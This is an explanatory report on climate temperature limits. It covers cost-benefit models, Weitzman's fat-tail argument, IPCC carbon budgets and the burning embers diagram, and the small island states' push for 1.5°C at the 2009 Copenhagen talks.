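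In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. In one, Stanford University researchers showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had inflated the global estimate. The Potsdam team corrected the data and changed how it controlled for underlying economic trends, which lowered the estimated 2050 loss to 17 per cent, according to the Daily Herald. The changes were too large for an ordinary correction, so the authors retracted the paper in December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They still hold that the damages outweigh the cost of ambitious emissions cuts, according to a PIK statement.

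None of the optima above relied on the retracted study, though Levermann worked on both that study and the Glanemann paper. Errors in one country's records noticeably changed the study's result for the whole world, which shows how fragile such estimates can be. A limit set by cost-benefit analysis may therefore change when the data change. The optimum in Nordhaus's own model fell by almost a degree between 2018 and 2024.

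### Working backwards from intolerable outcomes

Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues (1999), in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, set out the main alternative. One of them had devised it for the WBGU's 1995 calculation. The general method has four steps:

1. People name the outcomes they refuse to accept. Examples are the breakdown of the Atlantic Ocean circulation, a violation of human rights or too little food per person. Any policy that leads to one of these outcomes is out.
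2. Modellers calculate backwards from these constraints to find every emissions path that respects all of them.
3. They discard the paths that would demand unacceptable sacrifices, such as leaving people without the energy they need for basic purposes.
4. They choose the cheapest of the remaining paths.

A limit alone does not distinguish between the paths that stay within it. When Petschel-Held and colleagues calculated the path that allowed the most emissions within the WBGU's window, it began with 125 billion tonnes of carbon released at once, about sixteen years' worth. Emissions then rose slowly until 2010 and fell by a quarter in a single year. No real economy could do this, but the path stayed within the window. To get a usable result, the researchers had to add a constraint that emissions change smoothly.

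Supporters of a climate limit saw a practical problem with cost-benefit analysis. It needs a single measure of the world's welfare, which people can construct only after agreeing on how to share the burden between countries, how much future generations count and what a human life is worth in money. If governments agreed on all that, they would have little left to negotiate. Petschel-Held and colleagues observed that governments usually settle environmental questions by agreeing on acceptable limits, as they did for ozone and sulphur dioxide, without comparing costs and damage in detail.

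A fixed limit is consistent with maximizing welfare only under the strong assumption that damage rises extremely fast just beyond it. Barrage and Nordhaus likewise note that imposing the limit in their 2°C scenario is equivalent to assuming a sharp kink in the damage function at 2°C. Petschel-Held and colleagues thought that such sudden increases in damage might exist, for instance if the West Antarctic ice sheet melted, but that nobody could reliably say where they would occur. They presented their method as a way to avoid comparing damage with costs in money, but expected that negotiators might still have to make some of those comparisons later.

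The windows method therefore also depends on value judgements. The IPCC identified two in 2001: how much climate change people will accept in their own region, and how much they will pay to avoid it. These are easier to see than a discount rate in a model, because people with no training in economics can have an opinion on whether a food shortage is acceptable.

### Weitzman's argument about extreme outcomes

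Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, argued that cost-benefit studies of climate change largely ignored catastrophic outcomes, which mattered most. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) presented the argument as a theorem, and *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) restated it with less mathematics.

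He started from the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, taking 3°C as the middle estimate and assuming a 15 per cent chance that the true value was above 4.5°C. He then fitted a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability curve to these figures. The probability of extreme values shrinks very quickly on the thin-tailed curve and slowly on the fat-tailed one.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
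|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | less than 1 in a million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | about 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

Scientists cannot easily tell which curve is right, because observations mostly improve estimates near the middle and the world has little experience of extremes. Weitzman argued that this uncertainty about the probabilities itself makes the tail fatter, because averaging over the possible distributions gives extreme outcomes more weight.

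The expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 10°C of warming would destroy 90 per cent of world output. That possibility alone would add almost 1.3 per cent of output to the expected loss with the fat tail, but almost nothing with the thin tail. The 1.3 per cent is roughly the loss DICE-2023 gives for 2°C of warming that is certain to happen.

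Standard models missed this partly because their damages grew too slowly. In the 2008 version of DICE, 10°C of warming reduced output by only 19 per cent. If that happened two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. Weitzman contrasted this with Sherwood and Huber's estimate that, after 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat and humidity could at times kill a person within about six hours. He acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant DICE's damage formula to apply to such temperatures.

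He also questioned the assumption that wealth can make up for any loss. That may be reasonable if warming mainly raises food prices and demand for air conditioning, but less so if it destroys species or people's health. When economists changed DICE so that consumption could not easily replace such things, the model's optimal emissions cuts became much deeper, even without uncertainty about temperature.

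Weitzman's "dismal theorem" covers the extreme case, in which the tail is so fat and people dislike risk so strongly that potential losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the danger. Weitzman's practical conclusion was more modest. He saw the main purpose of keeping concentrations low as insurance against catastrophe. He noted that standard analyses let carbon dioxide settle at close to 700 ppm. On his fat-tailed curve, 700 ppm of all greenhouse gases combined gave a 3.2 per cent chance of at least 10°C of warming, compared with 0.83 per cent at 500 ppm.

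In his reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) attacked the theorem's assumptions, including the assumption that people would regard a total collapse of consumption as infinitely bad. If they did, he pointed out, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in a hundred billion billion. He thought it more realistic to treat collapse as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

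He also argued that the tail was not fat enough. Using ice-core records of past temperatures and carbon dioxide, he calculated an upper bound on climate sensitivity of roughly 12°C. He then examined severe economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that larger declines were rapidly less common than smaller ones. Given that pattern, the theorem would hold only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. He concluded that he had found no "loaded gun", though he agreed that extreme events could still strongly affect the best policy.

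Nordhaus's reply is persuasive about the infinite loss but does much less to weaken the case for insurance. A range capped at 12°C still includes the temperatures that worried Weitzman. The economic declines Nordhaus studied happened in single countries, mostly because of wars or changes in commodity prices, while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid. Those declines are poor evidence about a crisis affecting every country at once. Weitzman wrote in 2011 that he cared more about the basic idea than about the theorem's mathematical form.

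Weitzman's argument supports a limit but does not determine where it should be. Even at 400 ppm, his fat-tailed curve leaves a 0.2 per cent chance of 10°C of warming, so if any chance of catastrophe justified unlimited spending, no limit would be strict enough. People still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk.

### What a limit costs

Critics object that people can set a limit without ever stating what it would cost to meet. This objection applies to the WBGU's 1995 calculation, because it capped the cost of climate damage but did not count the cost of cutting emissions.

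Economists can calculate that price afterwards. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* explains that they can run DICE either to balance costs against damages or to find the cheapest way of meeting a temperature target. In DICE-2023, the 2°C limit requires a worldwide carbon price of $200 a tonne in 2050, compared with $115 at the optimum. The limit leaves the world about $12 trillion worse off than the optimum, or about 0.2 per cent of the present value of all future consumption. This small loss reflects the flat region around the optimum that appeared in the toy example.

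A government that accepted every number in DICE would therefore reject the limit by a narrow margin. One that thought avoiding the harms DICE omits, such as extinctions and the unlikely, extreme outcomes Weitzman described, was worth more than 0.2 per cent of consumption would choose the limit. Both calculations assume that every country cooperates and faces the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. The real costs would be higher.

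The objection is much stronger against 1.5°C. Barrage and Nordhaus found no realistic way to hold warming below that level in their model, which did not allow a temporary excess. Emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years, through either a fall in output of about 75 per cent or implausibly fast cuts. The model's social cost of carbon for 2020 is $3,557 a tonne, nearly fifty times the figure for 2°C. No government would pay that, so governments that endorse 1.5°C must in practice be trading off the limit against its cost, even if they do not say so.

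### Losses to people who did not agree to them

A cost-benefit model like DICE adds the whole world's gains and losses together. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of world output loses half its income to climate change, while everyone else becomes 1 per cent richer by burning cheap fuel. World output rises by about half a per cent, so the total shows an improvement. The people in that country never agreed to this, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to compensate them.

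Modellers know about this gap. Glanemann and colleagues acknowledge that a global analysis neglects who bears the damage and who pays to cut emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus write in their working paper that their approach does not defend the existing distribution of income, just as a marine biologist does not judge the eating habits of whales. That fairly describes a forecasting tool, but people who use the same total to decide how much warming to allow are also deciding whose losses other people's gains can outweigh.

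The ethical argument for a limit is that some losses are wrongs to the people who suffer them. If one person's emissions help destroy another's home, a third person's profit does not make up for it. Compensation might, but only if the victims receive it and would accept it in exchange. Many of the people most at risk emitted very little, and people not yet born cannot say whether they would accept compensation. Petschel-Held and colleagues accounted for such wrongs by treating respect for human rights as a condition every policy must meet, whatever its other benefits.

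Deaths are the hardest harm to weigh against costs. Climate economists can estimate the deaths from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide without putting a price on them, but *The mortality cost of carbon* explains that to calculate an optimal policy, they must convert the deaths into money and discount them. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a death a century from now counts for about a fiftieth of a death today, before any adjustment for rising incomes.

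Economists can partly answer this objection by giving more weight to losses among poor people, or by modeling regions separately, as Nordhaus does in a regional version of DICE. Such weights would change the conclusion about the imaginary country above, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh any loss.

The argument from consent has a difficulty, because cutting emissions also imposes costs on people who did not agree to them, such as a poor family whose cooking fuel becomes more expensive. A rule against all losses without consent would forbid both warming and the measures to stop it. The argument works only if some losses, such as losing life, home or enough food, matter in a way that higher prices usually do not. The poor family then has the same protection, which is why the windows method sets minimum standards for energy as well as for the climate.

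People lose homes and livelihoods to warming well below 2°C. Anyone who believes that such losses can never be offset therefore has a reason to want a stricter limit, and compensation for the harm that still occurs.

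## How much risk does a temperature limit accept?

A limit of 2°C sets a level of risk only when governments also decide how sure they want to be of staying below it and how much harm they will accept from warming up to that limit. Scientists use carbon budgets to calculate the odds of staying below the limit, and a diagram nicknamed the "burning embers" to summarize the harm.

### Why total emissions matter

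A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below a stated level of warming. Such a total exists because carbon dioxide causes warming almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but this is roughly offset because the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as they add up, so more of each new tonne stays in the air.

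The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the world by 0.45°C. People emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at that rate gives 1.1°C, very close to the warming that had occurred. The match is partly luck, because particles from air pollution, which reflect sunlight, offset most of the warming from methane and other gases.

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 therefore causes about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 2030. Warming from carbon dioxide also continues until net emissions, meaning emissions minus what people remove from the air, reach zero. Any temperature limit thus implies a finite total of net emissions and an eventual end to them.

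### The formula for the remaining budget

The IPCC takes the warming limit, subtracts the warming that other causes have used up or will use up, and converts what is left into tonnes of carbon dioxide:

remaining budget = (L − H − N − Z) / R − F

L is the limit and H is the warming people have caused so far. N is the further warming expected from everything other than carbon dioxide. Z is any warming that occurs after carbon dioxide emissions stop, and R is the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide. F allows for processes that the models behind the other terms leave out, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost.

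H is an average over a recent decade, so the formula gives the budget from the middle of that decade. To get the budget from today, scientists also subtract what the world has emitted since then. The table shows the inputs for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, first from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment of 2021 and then from the latest update, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026).

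| Term | Sixth Assessment | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Warming so far (H) | 1.07°C (2010–2019) | 1.24°C (2016–2025) |
| Further warming from other causes (N) | about 0.1°C | 0.10°C |
| Warming after emissions stop (Z) | 0 | 0 |
| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes (R) | 0.45°C | 0.45°C |
| Feedbacks (F) | about 10 billion tonnes | 7 billion tonnes |
| Emissions since the middle of the decade | about 210 billion tonnes | 213 billion tonnes |
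| Remaining budget | 500 billion tonnes from 2020 | 130 billion tonnes from 2026 |

In the Sixth Assessment, subtracting 1.07°C of past warming and 0.1°C of expected further warming from other emissions from the 1.5°C limit leaves 0.33°C for carbon dioxide. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, that allows about 730 billion tonnes from the start of 2015. Subtracting an allowance for feedbacks and five years of emissions leaves a little over 510 billion tonnes, which the IPCC rounds to 500 billion.

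The other odds come from changing R. The IPCC thinks R probably lies between 0.27 and 0.63°C, with about a one-in-six chance that it is higher than 0.63. A budget with an 83% chance of success is one that would still work if R were 0.63, and the same arithmetic then gives 300 billion tonnes. For a 67% chance R is about 0.53, and the budget is 400 billion. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes' *Carbon Budget Briefing Note* reproduces the IPCC's figures for 50% and 83%, and Gieseke and Meinshausen, in *Carbon Budget*, those for 67%:

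| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 900 |

These figures are in billions of tonnes of CO2, counted from the start of 2020. Raising the chance of staying below 1.5°C from 50% to 83% means emitting 200 billion tonnes less, about five years of emissions at the present rate.

### The budget in 2026

Six years later the budgets are much smaller. Forster and colleagues give these figures, in billions of tonnes from the start of 2026:

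| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 1,210 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

If the world emits another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, it has slightly less than a 10% chance of staying below 1.5°C, an even chance of staying below 1.7°C and a better than 90% chance of staying below 2°C. Whether those emissions seem reckless or prudent therefore depends on which limit people have in mind.

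The carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C fell by 370 billion tonnes. Only about two-thirds of that fall came from emissions, which totalled about 250 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2025. Roughly another 100 billion came from newer models that give more weight to air pollution. Greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by more than 1.5°C on average in 2016–2025, but particle pollution offset part of that warming. As countries clean up their air, more of it will appear. Recent temperatures were also higher than expected, which reduced the budget by a few tens of billions more.

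At the 2025 emissions rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, a budget of 130 billion tonnes would last a little over three years. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) projected that the 30 billion tonnes associated with an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C would run out during 2026, and they had run out by December.

The newest estimate is slightly higher. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published in November, puts the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions. The project normally quotes budgets for an even chance. Its figure for January 2026 had been 170 billion, 40 billion more than Forster and colleagues found, though the two teams differed by only 5 billion for 2°C. That 40 billion gap is small beside total past emissions, but it is nearly a third of Forster and colleagues'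 1.5°C budget. With R at 0.45, revising past warming by just 0.01°C changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, or about half a year of emissions. The method is therefore not precise enough to give the exact year in which the 1.5°C budget will run out.

### What the odds leave out

The percentages in these tables cover uncertainty only in R, not in warming so far. Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming in 2016–2025 at 1.24°C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C. At the top of that range, warming has already reached the 1.5°C limit.

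The budgets also assume that governments cut other pollutants. In the underlying scenarios, methane emissions fall by about half and nitrous oxide emissions by about a fifth between 2020 and 2050. Larger or smaller cuts would raise or lower the budget by around 200 billion tonnes, more than the entire budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Climate research cannot remove this uncertainty because it depends on what people do.

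The allowance for feedbacks is small mainly because so little warming remains before 1.5°C. According to the IPCC's *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, modelled releases from permafrost alone range from the equivalent of 14 to 175 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for each degree of warming. This range matters more for higher temperature limits. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C treated feedbacks more crudely, subtracting a flat 100 billion tonnes from its budgets for this century, as the climate science blog RealClimate explained in 2021.

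In an article republished by Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, one group of researchers described combining several of these uncertainties. For 1.5°C, they found a budget of 440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 at even odds and 230 billion at odds of two in three. The IPCC's figures were 500 billion and 400 billion, so the wider calculation cut the budget by 12% at even odds and by more than 40% at two in three. When Forster and colleagues included more sources of uncertainty, some budgets for low limits with a high chance of success turned negative, meaning that the world would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to meet those limits.

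### What a 67% chance leaves over

A 67% chance of staying below 2°C is a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. How bad that would be depends on the size of the excess, which is not in the budget tables but can be calculated from the formula. Suppose the world emits the 860 billion tonnes that correspond to a 67% chance. If R is 0.63, warming reaches about 2.1°C. If R is 0.76, warming reaches about 2.25°C, and the chance of R being at least that high is roughly one in twenty if it follows a normal distribution. Most of the possible excesses would therefore be small, at least if R is the only thing that differs from its estimate.

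This result depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, which gives extreme outcomes very little probability. Weitzman argued that evidence about the middle of a distribution reveals little about its extremes. R is better constrained than the climate sensitivity he wrote about, partly because it concerns warming over decades instead of many centuries. Even so, two policies could both meet a 67% standard and leave very different chances of reaching 3°C, because the standard concerns only the middle of the range.

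Governments never voted for a 67% or a 50% chance of staying within the temperature limits, and the Paris Agreement sets those limits without giving odds. The IPCC says that a carbon budget needs a stated probability, but it leaves the choice to readers and publishes budgets for several. It defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "more likely than not" as more than 50%, and researchers have tended to use those two thresholds to sort emissions scenarios. In its 2023 synthesis, the IPCC compared planned emissions with budgets that would "more likely than not" limit warming to 1.5°C, and with budgets giving 67% and 83% chances of staying below 2°C. Governments approve the summaries of these reports line by line, so they have seen the odds, but approving a summary does not mean accepting a one-in-three chance of failure.

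The weaker standard for the 1.5°C limit probably reflects how little of its emissions budget was left. If that limit is also meant to guard against 2°C of warming, the standard is stricter than it looks. The budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes, far less than the 600 billion that give a 90% chance of staying below 2°C.

Engineers work to much stricter limits on risk. Aviation authorities require that a failure likely to destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Bureau of Reclamation aims for less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year that one of its large dams fails, and the US nuclear regulator uses the same figure as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core. Over 75 years, one in 10,000 per year adds up to less than 1%, compared with 33% for exceeding 2°C under the usual standard. These figures aren't directly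 comparable, however. The engineering figures describe how often one installation among many suffers a definite accident, and engineers can check them partly against experience. The climate figure reflects uncertainty about a single planet, and warming of 2.05°C would not be a distinct disaster in the way a dam failure is. It would be fairer to compare a dam failure with an event such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but nobody has odds of similar quality for that. Regulators can also refuse to license an aircraft or a reactor, while no regulator has similar power over global emissions.

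### The burning embers

The IPCC judges the harm at each temperature using five "reasons for concern", the categories of risk that it introduced in 2001. The diagram gives each category a vertical bar, with temperature rising up the side. The bar starts white at the bottom, where experts see little or no added risk, and passes through yellow (moderate) to red (high). In 2014 the IPCC added purple for very high risk, where severe harm is hard to reverse and people or ecosystems have little ability to adapt. The colours blend into one another because the experts do not think risk jumps at a particular temperature.

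Experts assign the colours by judgement, considering how large and how likely the harm is, when it would come, whether it is reversible and how well people could adapt. For the Sixth Assessment, they followed a formal procedure. Each expert used the evidence to estimate where a transition began and ended, then the group compared the answers, argued about the differences and revised them. The published diagram gives a range for each transition and the group's confidence in it.

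Almost every revision of the diagram has moved the colours down the bars, to lower temperatures. In the 2001 version, which measured warming from 1990, the bar for abrupt large-scale changes such as the loss of an ice sheet turned red only after several degrees. The climate scientist Timothy Lenton and his colleagues recalled in *Nature* in 2019 that the IPCC had at first thought such changes likely only above about 5°C. The 2007 assessment described higher risks in its text but left out the diagram, which some governments had objected to. Joel Smith and colleagues published an updated diagram in a journal in 2009.

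The next table shows the warming at which risk passes from moderate to high, according to the 2014 assessment and the 2018 report on 1.5°C. The 2014 assessment measured warming relative to 1986–2005, so the table adds 0.6°C to its figures to match the pre-industrial baseline.

| Reason for concern | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | about 1.6°C | 1–1.5°C |
| Uneven distribution of losses | about 2.6°C | 1.5–2°C |
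| Losses to the world as a whole | about 3.6°C | 1.5–2.5°C |
| Abrupt large-scale changes | above 3.6°C | 1–2.5°C |

Experts already considered the risk to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs, high. In 2014 they expected it to become very high at about 2.6°C. The 2022 volume on impacts put the shift to very high risk between 1.2 and 2°C, with a middle estimate of 1.5°C. Human-caused warming is already within that range, having reached 1.37°C in 2025 according to Forster and colleagues. The 2022 volume also found that all five risk categories would reach very high risk somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5°C, while the 2014 diagram showed very high risk for only two of them.

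It's hard to say how much of this shift reflects new knowledge. "High risk" has no unit, the panels had different members, and each panel knew where the last one had drawn its lines. But the later panels, unlike the 2001 panel, could observe a world about 1°C warmer, with reefs bleaching and heatwaves intensifying at temperatures the first diagram had coloured pale. The run of revisions in the same direction also suggests that the early panels were too optimistic, since random disagreement between experts would have moved some of the lines up.

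When EU leaders confirmed the 2°C limit in 2005, the current diagram was the one from 2001, which placed 2°C below the red zone for abrupt changes and for losses to the world as a whole. By 2018, the diagram placed 2°C past the transition to high risk for extreme weather and within the transition range for the other two categories. Experts now expected more harm at 2°C, so a government that kept the limit was accepting more risk than before without having decided to.

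### What the global average hides

Some places warm faster than the global average. Land warms faster than the sea, and Mika Rantanen and colleagues found in 2022 that the Arctic had warmed nearly four times as fast as the world since 1979. Extreme temperatures can rise faster too. Averaged over land, the hottest day of the year was 1.92°C hotter in 2016–2025 than in 1850–1900, according to Forster and colleagues, while the global average had risen by 1.26°C. A global limit of 1.5°C therefore allows the hottest days on land to warm by considerably more than 1.5°C.

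Extreme heat has also become more common in the sea. Forster and colleagues counted the days on which each part of the ocean was hotter than on 99% of comparable days in 1985–2014. The ocean averaged 26 such days a year in 2000–2009 and 58 in 2016–2025, with a peak of 82 in 2024. People who depend on a reef for fish or tourism experience those days, whatever the annual mean temperature.

The same warming also does more damage in some places than in others. The IPCC's 2022 volume on impacts reported that between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was fifteen times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in the least vulnerable ones. The bar for uneven distribution of losses is meant to reflect this, but it covers the whole world, so it doesn't show the risk to a family in the Sahel.

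Sea level is the clearest case of a harm that a temperature limit does not cap. The sea has risen by about 23 centimetres since 1901, and in 2018–2025 it rose by 3.8 millimetres a year, twice the average rate since 1901. Oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly to warming that the sea will keep rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising. In its 2021 report on physical science, the IPCC projected a rise of 2 to 6 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 2°C. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of nine coral islands, lies on average less than 3 metres above the sea. Raising the odds of staying below 2°C from 67% to 90% would help its people, but most of the danger they face would remain even if warming stayed below 2°C.

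## How did 2°C enter the UN talks, and why did small islands want 1.5°C?

When the leaders of the large economies recognized the 2°C limit at L'Aquila in July 2009, the states most exposed to rising seas had already decided that it was too high. They belonged to the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating group of small islands and low-lying coastal states founded in 1990, which had 42 members in 2009. The alliance has no charter, budget or secretariat (Bolon 2018, *1.5 to Stay Alive*). The member holding the chair speaks for it. At the time that was Grenada, represented by its UN ambassador, Dessima Williams.

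The members of the Alliance of Small Island States face different levels of danger. Papua New Guinea has mountains and Singapore is wealthy, but Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Maldives and the Marshall Islands consist almost entirely of atolls, which are rings of low coral islands with no higher ground to move to. Floods can make an atoll uninhabitable long before the sea covers it, because they push salt into the thin layer of fresh groundwater that people use for drinking and farming. Warming also kills the reefs that feed the islanders and break the waves.

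### How the islands arrived at 1.5°C

The small islands' demand for 1.5°C dates from 2008. According to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*, their alliance commissioned scientists at the Potsdam Institute to study the effects of 2°C so it could decide whether to push for a stricter limit. Tuvalu's negotiator concluded that anything above 2°C would be disastrous for his country, and Tuvalu decided to support a limit "well below" 1.5°C.

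The alliance spent 2009 recruiting support. The day after the L'Aquila announcement, Williams told reporters that 2°C exceeded safe thresholds for small islands, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Alliance of Small Island States on Climate Change* (2009). In August the group of least developed countries joined the alliance's demand. Together the two groups had 80 members and about 800 million people, according to AirClim's *Island states demand 95 per cent emission cuts*. In September Williams gave negotiators the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Later that month the islands' leaders adopted AOSIS's *Declaration on Climate Change 2009*, which called for warming "well below 1.5° C" and greenhouse gas concentrations well below 350 ppm of carbon dioxide equivalent.

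The alliance set out a scientific case with three parts in a press release that the Solomon Times (2009) published. One part was that members were already reporting eroded coasts, floods and bleached coral at 0.8°C of warming.

Another was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC had projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, not counting any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea. Williams said that newer research pointed to at least one metre and perhaps two, presenting the high end of the research as the expected outcome. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely rise of about 0.3 to 1 metre, depending on emissions, though it could not rule out 2 metres. Even the lower figures are serious for a country as low-lying as Tuvalu.

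The third part was the concentration limit, which the islands chose more carefully than the European ministers had in 1996. Under the IPCC's formula, 350 ppm leads to about 1.0°C of eventual warming if the climate sensitivity is 3°C, and to just under 1.5°C if it is 4.5°C. Warming would therefore stay below the islands' limit even at the top of the accepted sensitivity range, whereas the ministers' 550 ppm would exceed their 2°C limit there. But carbon dioxide alone had already reached about 387 ppm in 2009, so the islands were asking the world to bring the concentration back down, which would take far deeper cuts than any large emitter had offered.

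There was stronger evidence that 2°C was dangerous for atolls than that 1.5°C was safe. Few studies at the time compared the two levels directly. The IPCC later estimated that even if warming stops at 1.5°C, the sea will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years. In their formal texts, the islands asked for "well below" 1.5°C, which allowed for the possibility that 1.5°C was unsafe. Their slogan, "1.5 to stay alive", made 1.5°C sound like the line between survival and extinction, although the islands would still lose land at that level.

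Williams also told reporters that a temperature goal was not enough. Because temperatures take decades to respond to emissions, she wanted emissions targets measured against 1990 levels.

### Who wrote the Copenhagen Accord

Governments had given themselves until COP15, in Copenhagen in December 2009, to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first targets. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) gives the opening positions. Grenada, speaking for AOSIS, called for a legally binding outcome and limits of 1.5°C and 350 ppm. Australia, speaking for a group of rich countries outside the EU, supported a 2°C limit and a 50 per cent cut in global emissions by 2050. Papua New Guinea proposed letting a two-thirds majority of the parties make decisions, arguing that consensus produced only "the lowest common denominator", but the conference could not agree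 on this.

On the third day Tuvalu asked for formal talks on a new legally binding protocol. Many islands and some African states backed the request, while China, India and Saudi Arabia opposed it. Common Dreams (2009) reported that the opponents feared a new protocol would replace the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only rich countries to cut emissions. The dispute exposed a division among developing countries, which usually negotiated as one bloc. The islands wanted all large emitters to act, including those now in that bloc.

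The Danish hosts had meanwhile prepared their own compromise text. *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup 2010), a study based on interviews with Danish ministers and officials, describes how *The Guardian* published a leaked draft on the second day. Developing countries denounced it as unfair, and the parties later refused to let Denmark present its updated version. With more than a hundred heads of state arriving and no usable text, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, gathered a small group of leaders on the evening of Thursday 17 December. Their officials worked through the night and settled two and a half of the twelve paragraphs, according to Dialogue Earth's *The last minute deal*. On Friday the leaders began drafting the text themselves.

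Counts of the group range from 25 to 33 countries. Rajamani (2010), in *The Making and Unmaking of the Copenhagen Accord*, lists the United States, China, India, Brazil, Russia and Saudi Arabia among its members, along with four AOSIS states: the Bahamas, Grenada, the Maldives and Papua New Guinea. Rasmussen left out the left-wing Latin American alliance that included Bolivia, Venezuela and Cuba. Rajamani presumes he thought they would prevent a deal, and judges that he was wrong to gamble that they would accept it afterwards.

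Late on Friday, President Obama walked in on a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa and settled the last big dispute with them, over how other countries could check China's emissions cuts. He then announced the agreement to the press and flew home. Many delegates first learned of the Accord from the internet. The larger group had negotiated most of the Accord, but people often describe it as the work of five countries because of how the talks ended.

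### Why the Accord named a temperature

UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* recognizes "the scientific view" that the rise in global temperature should be below 2°C. The small islands had their own scientific advice that 2°C was too high. This wording was easier for them to accept because a government can recognize a view without sharing it. The accord does not specify the baseline for measuring the 2°C.

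Earlier drafts had included more numbers. Scientific American's *Draft text of new "Copenhagen Accord"* reproduced one that aimed to cut global emissions by 50 per cent. The final version dropped that target and called for global emissions to peak "as soon as possible". It also dropped a promise by the rich countries to cut their own emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. According to Meilstrup, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, asked in exasperation why they could not even state what they themselves were prepared to do.

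A developing country might object to rich countries' promise to cut their emissions by 80 per cent while the world halved its total. Together, the two targets would have capped developing countries' emissions without mentioning them. Suppose that rich countries emitted 60 units in 1990 and developing countries 40. Halving the total leaves 50 units. If rich countries cut their emissions by 80 per cent, they use 12, which leaves developing countries 38, slightly less than they emitted in 1990. By 2009 China's emissions had roughly tripled since 1990.

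A temperature limit alone sets no such cap. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, made the same point a few weeks later. According to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research and advocacy group, he listed the choice of 2°C, rather than a percentage cut or a concentration of 350 ppm, as a victory for Brazil, South Africa, India and China over the Americans and Europeans. European governments had promoted the 2°C limit for thirteen years, and it suited the emerging economies because it committed them to little.

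### Who removed 1.5°C?

The Accord mentions 1.5°C only at its end, as one of the matters to consider in an assessment due by 2015. The best-known account of how it got there is an article by Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who was in the room, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2009). He wrote that in the final session the Chinese delegate insisted on removing the number. Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, fought to keep it with support from the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, demanding, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" Lynas wrote that the number stayed, but that the language around it made it "all but meaningless".

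Lynas was advising Nasheed at the time, so he was not a neutral witness, but others at the conference corroborated parts of his story. Meilstrup's sources also described China resisting figures for emissions cuts, and Papua New Guinea's delegate complained in plenary that officials sent by some developing countries had removed much of the substance from the text. France's delegate said his country, too, had fought to include 1.5°C.

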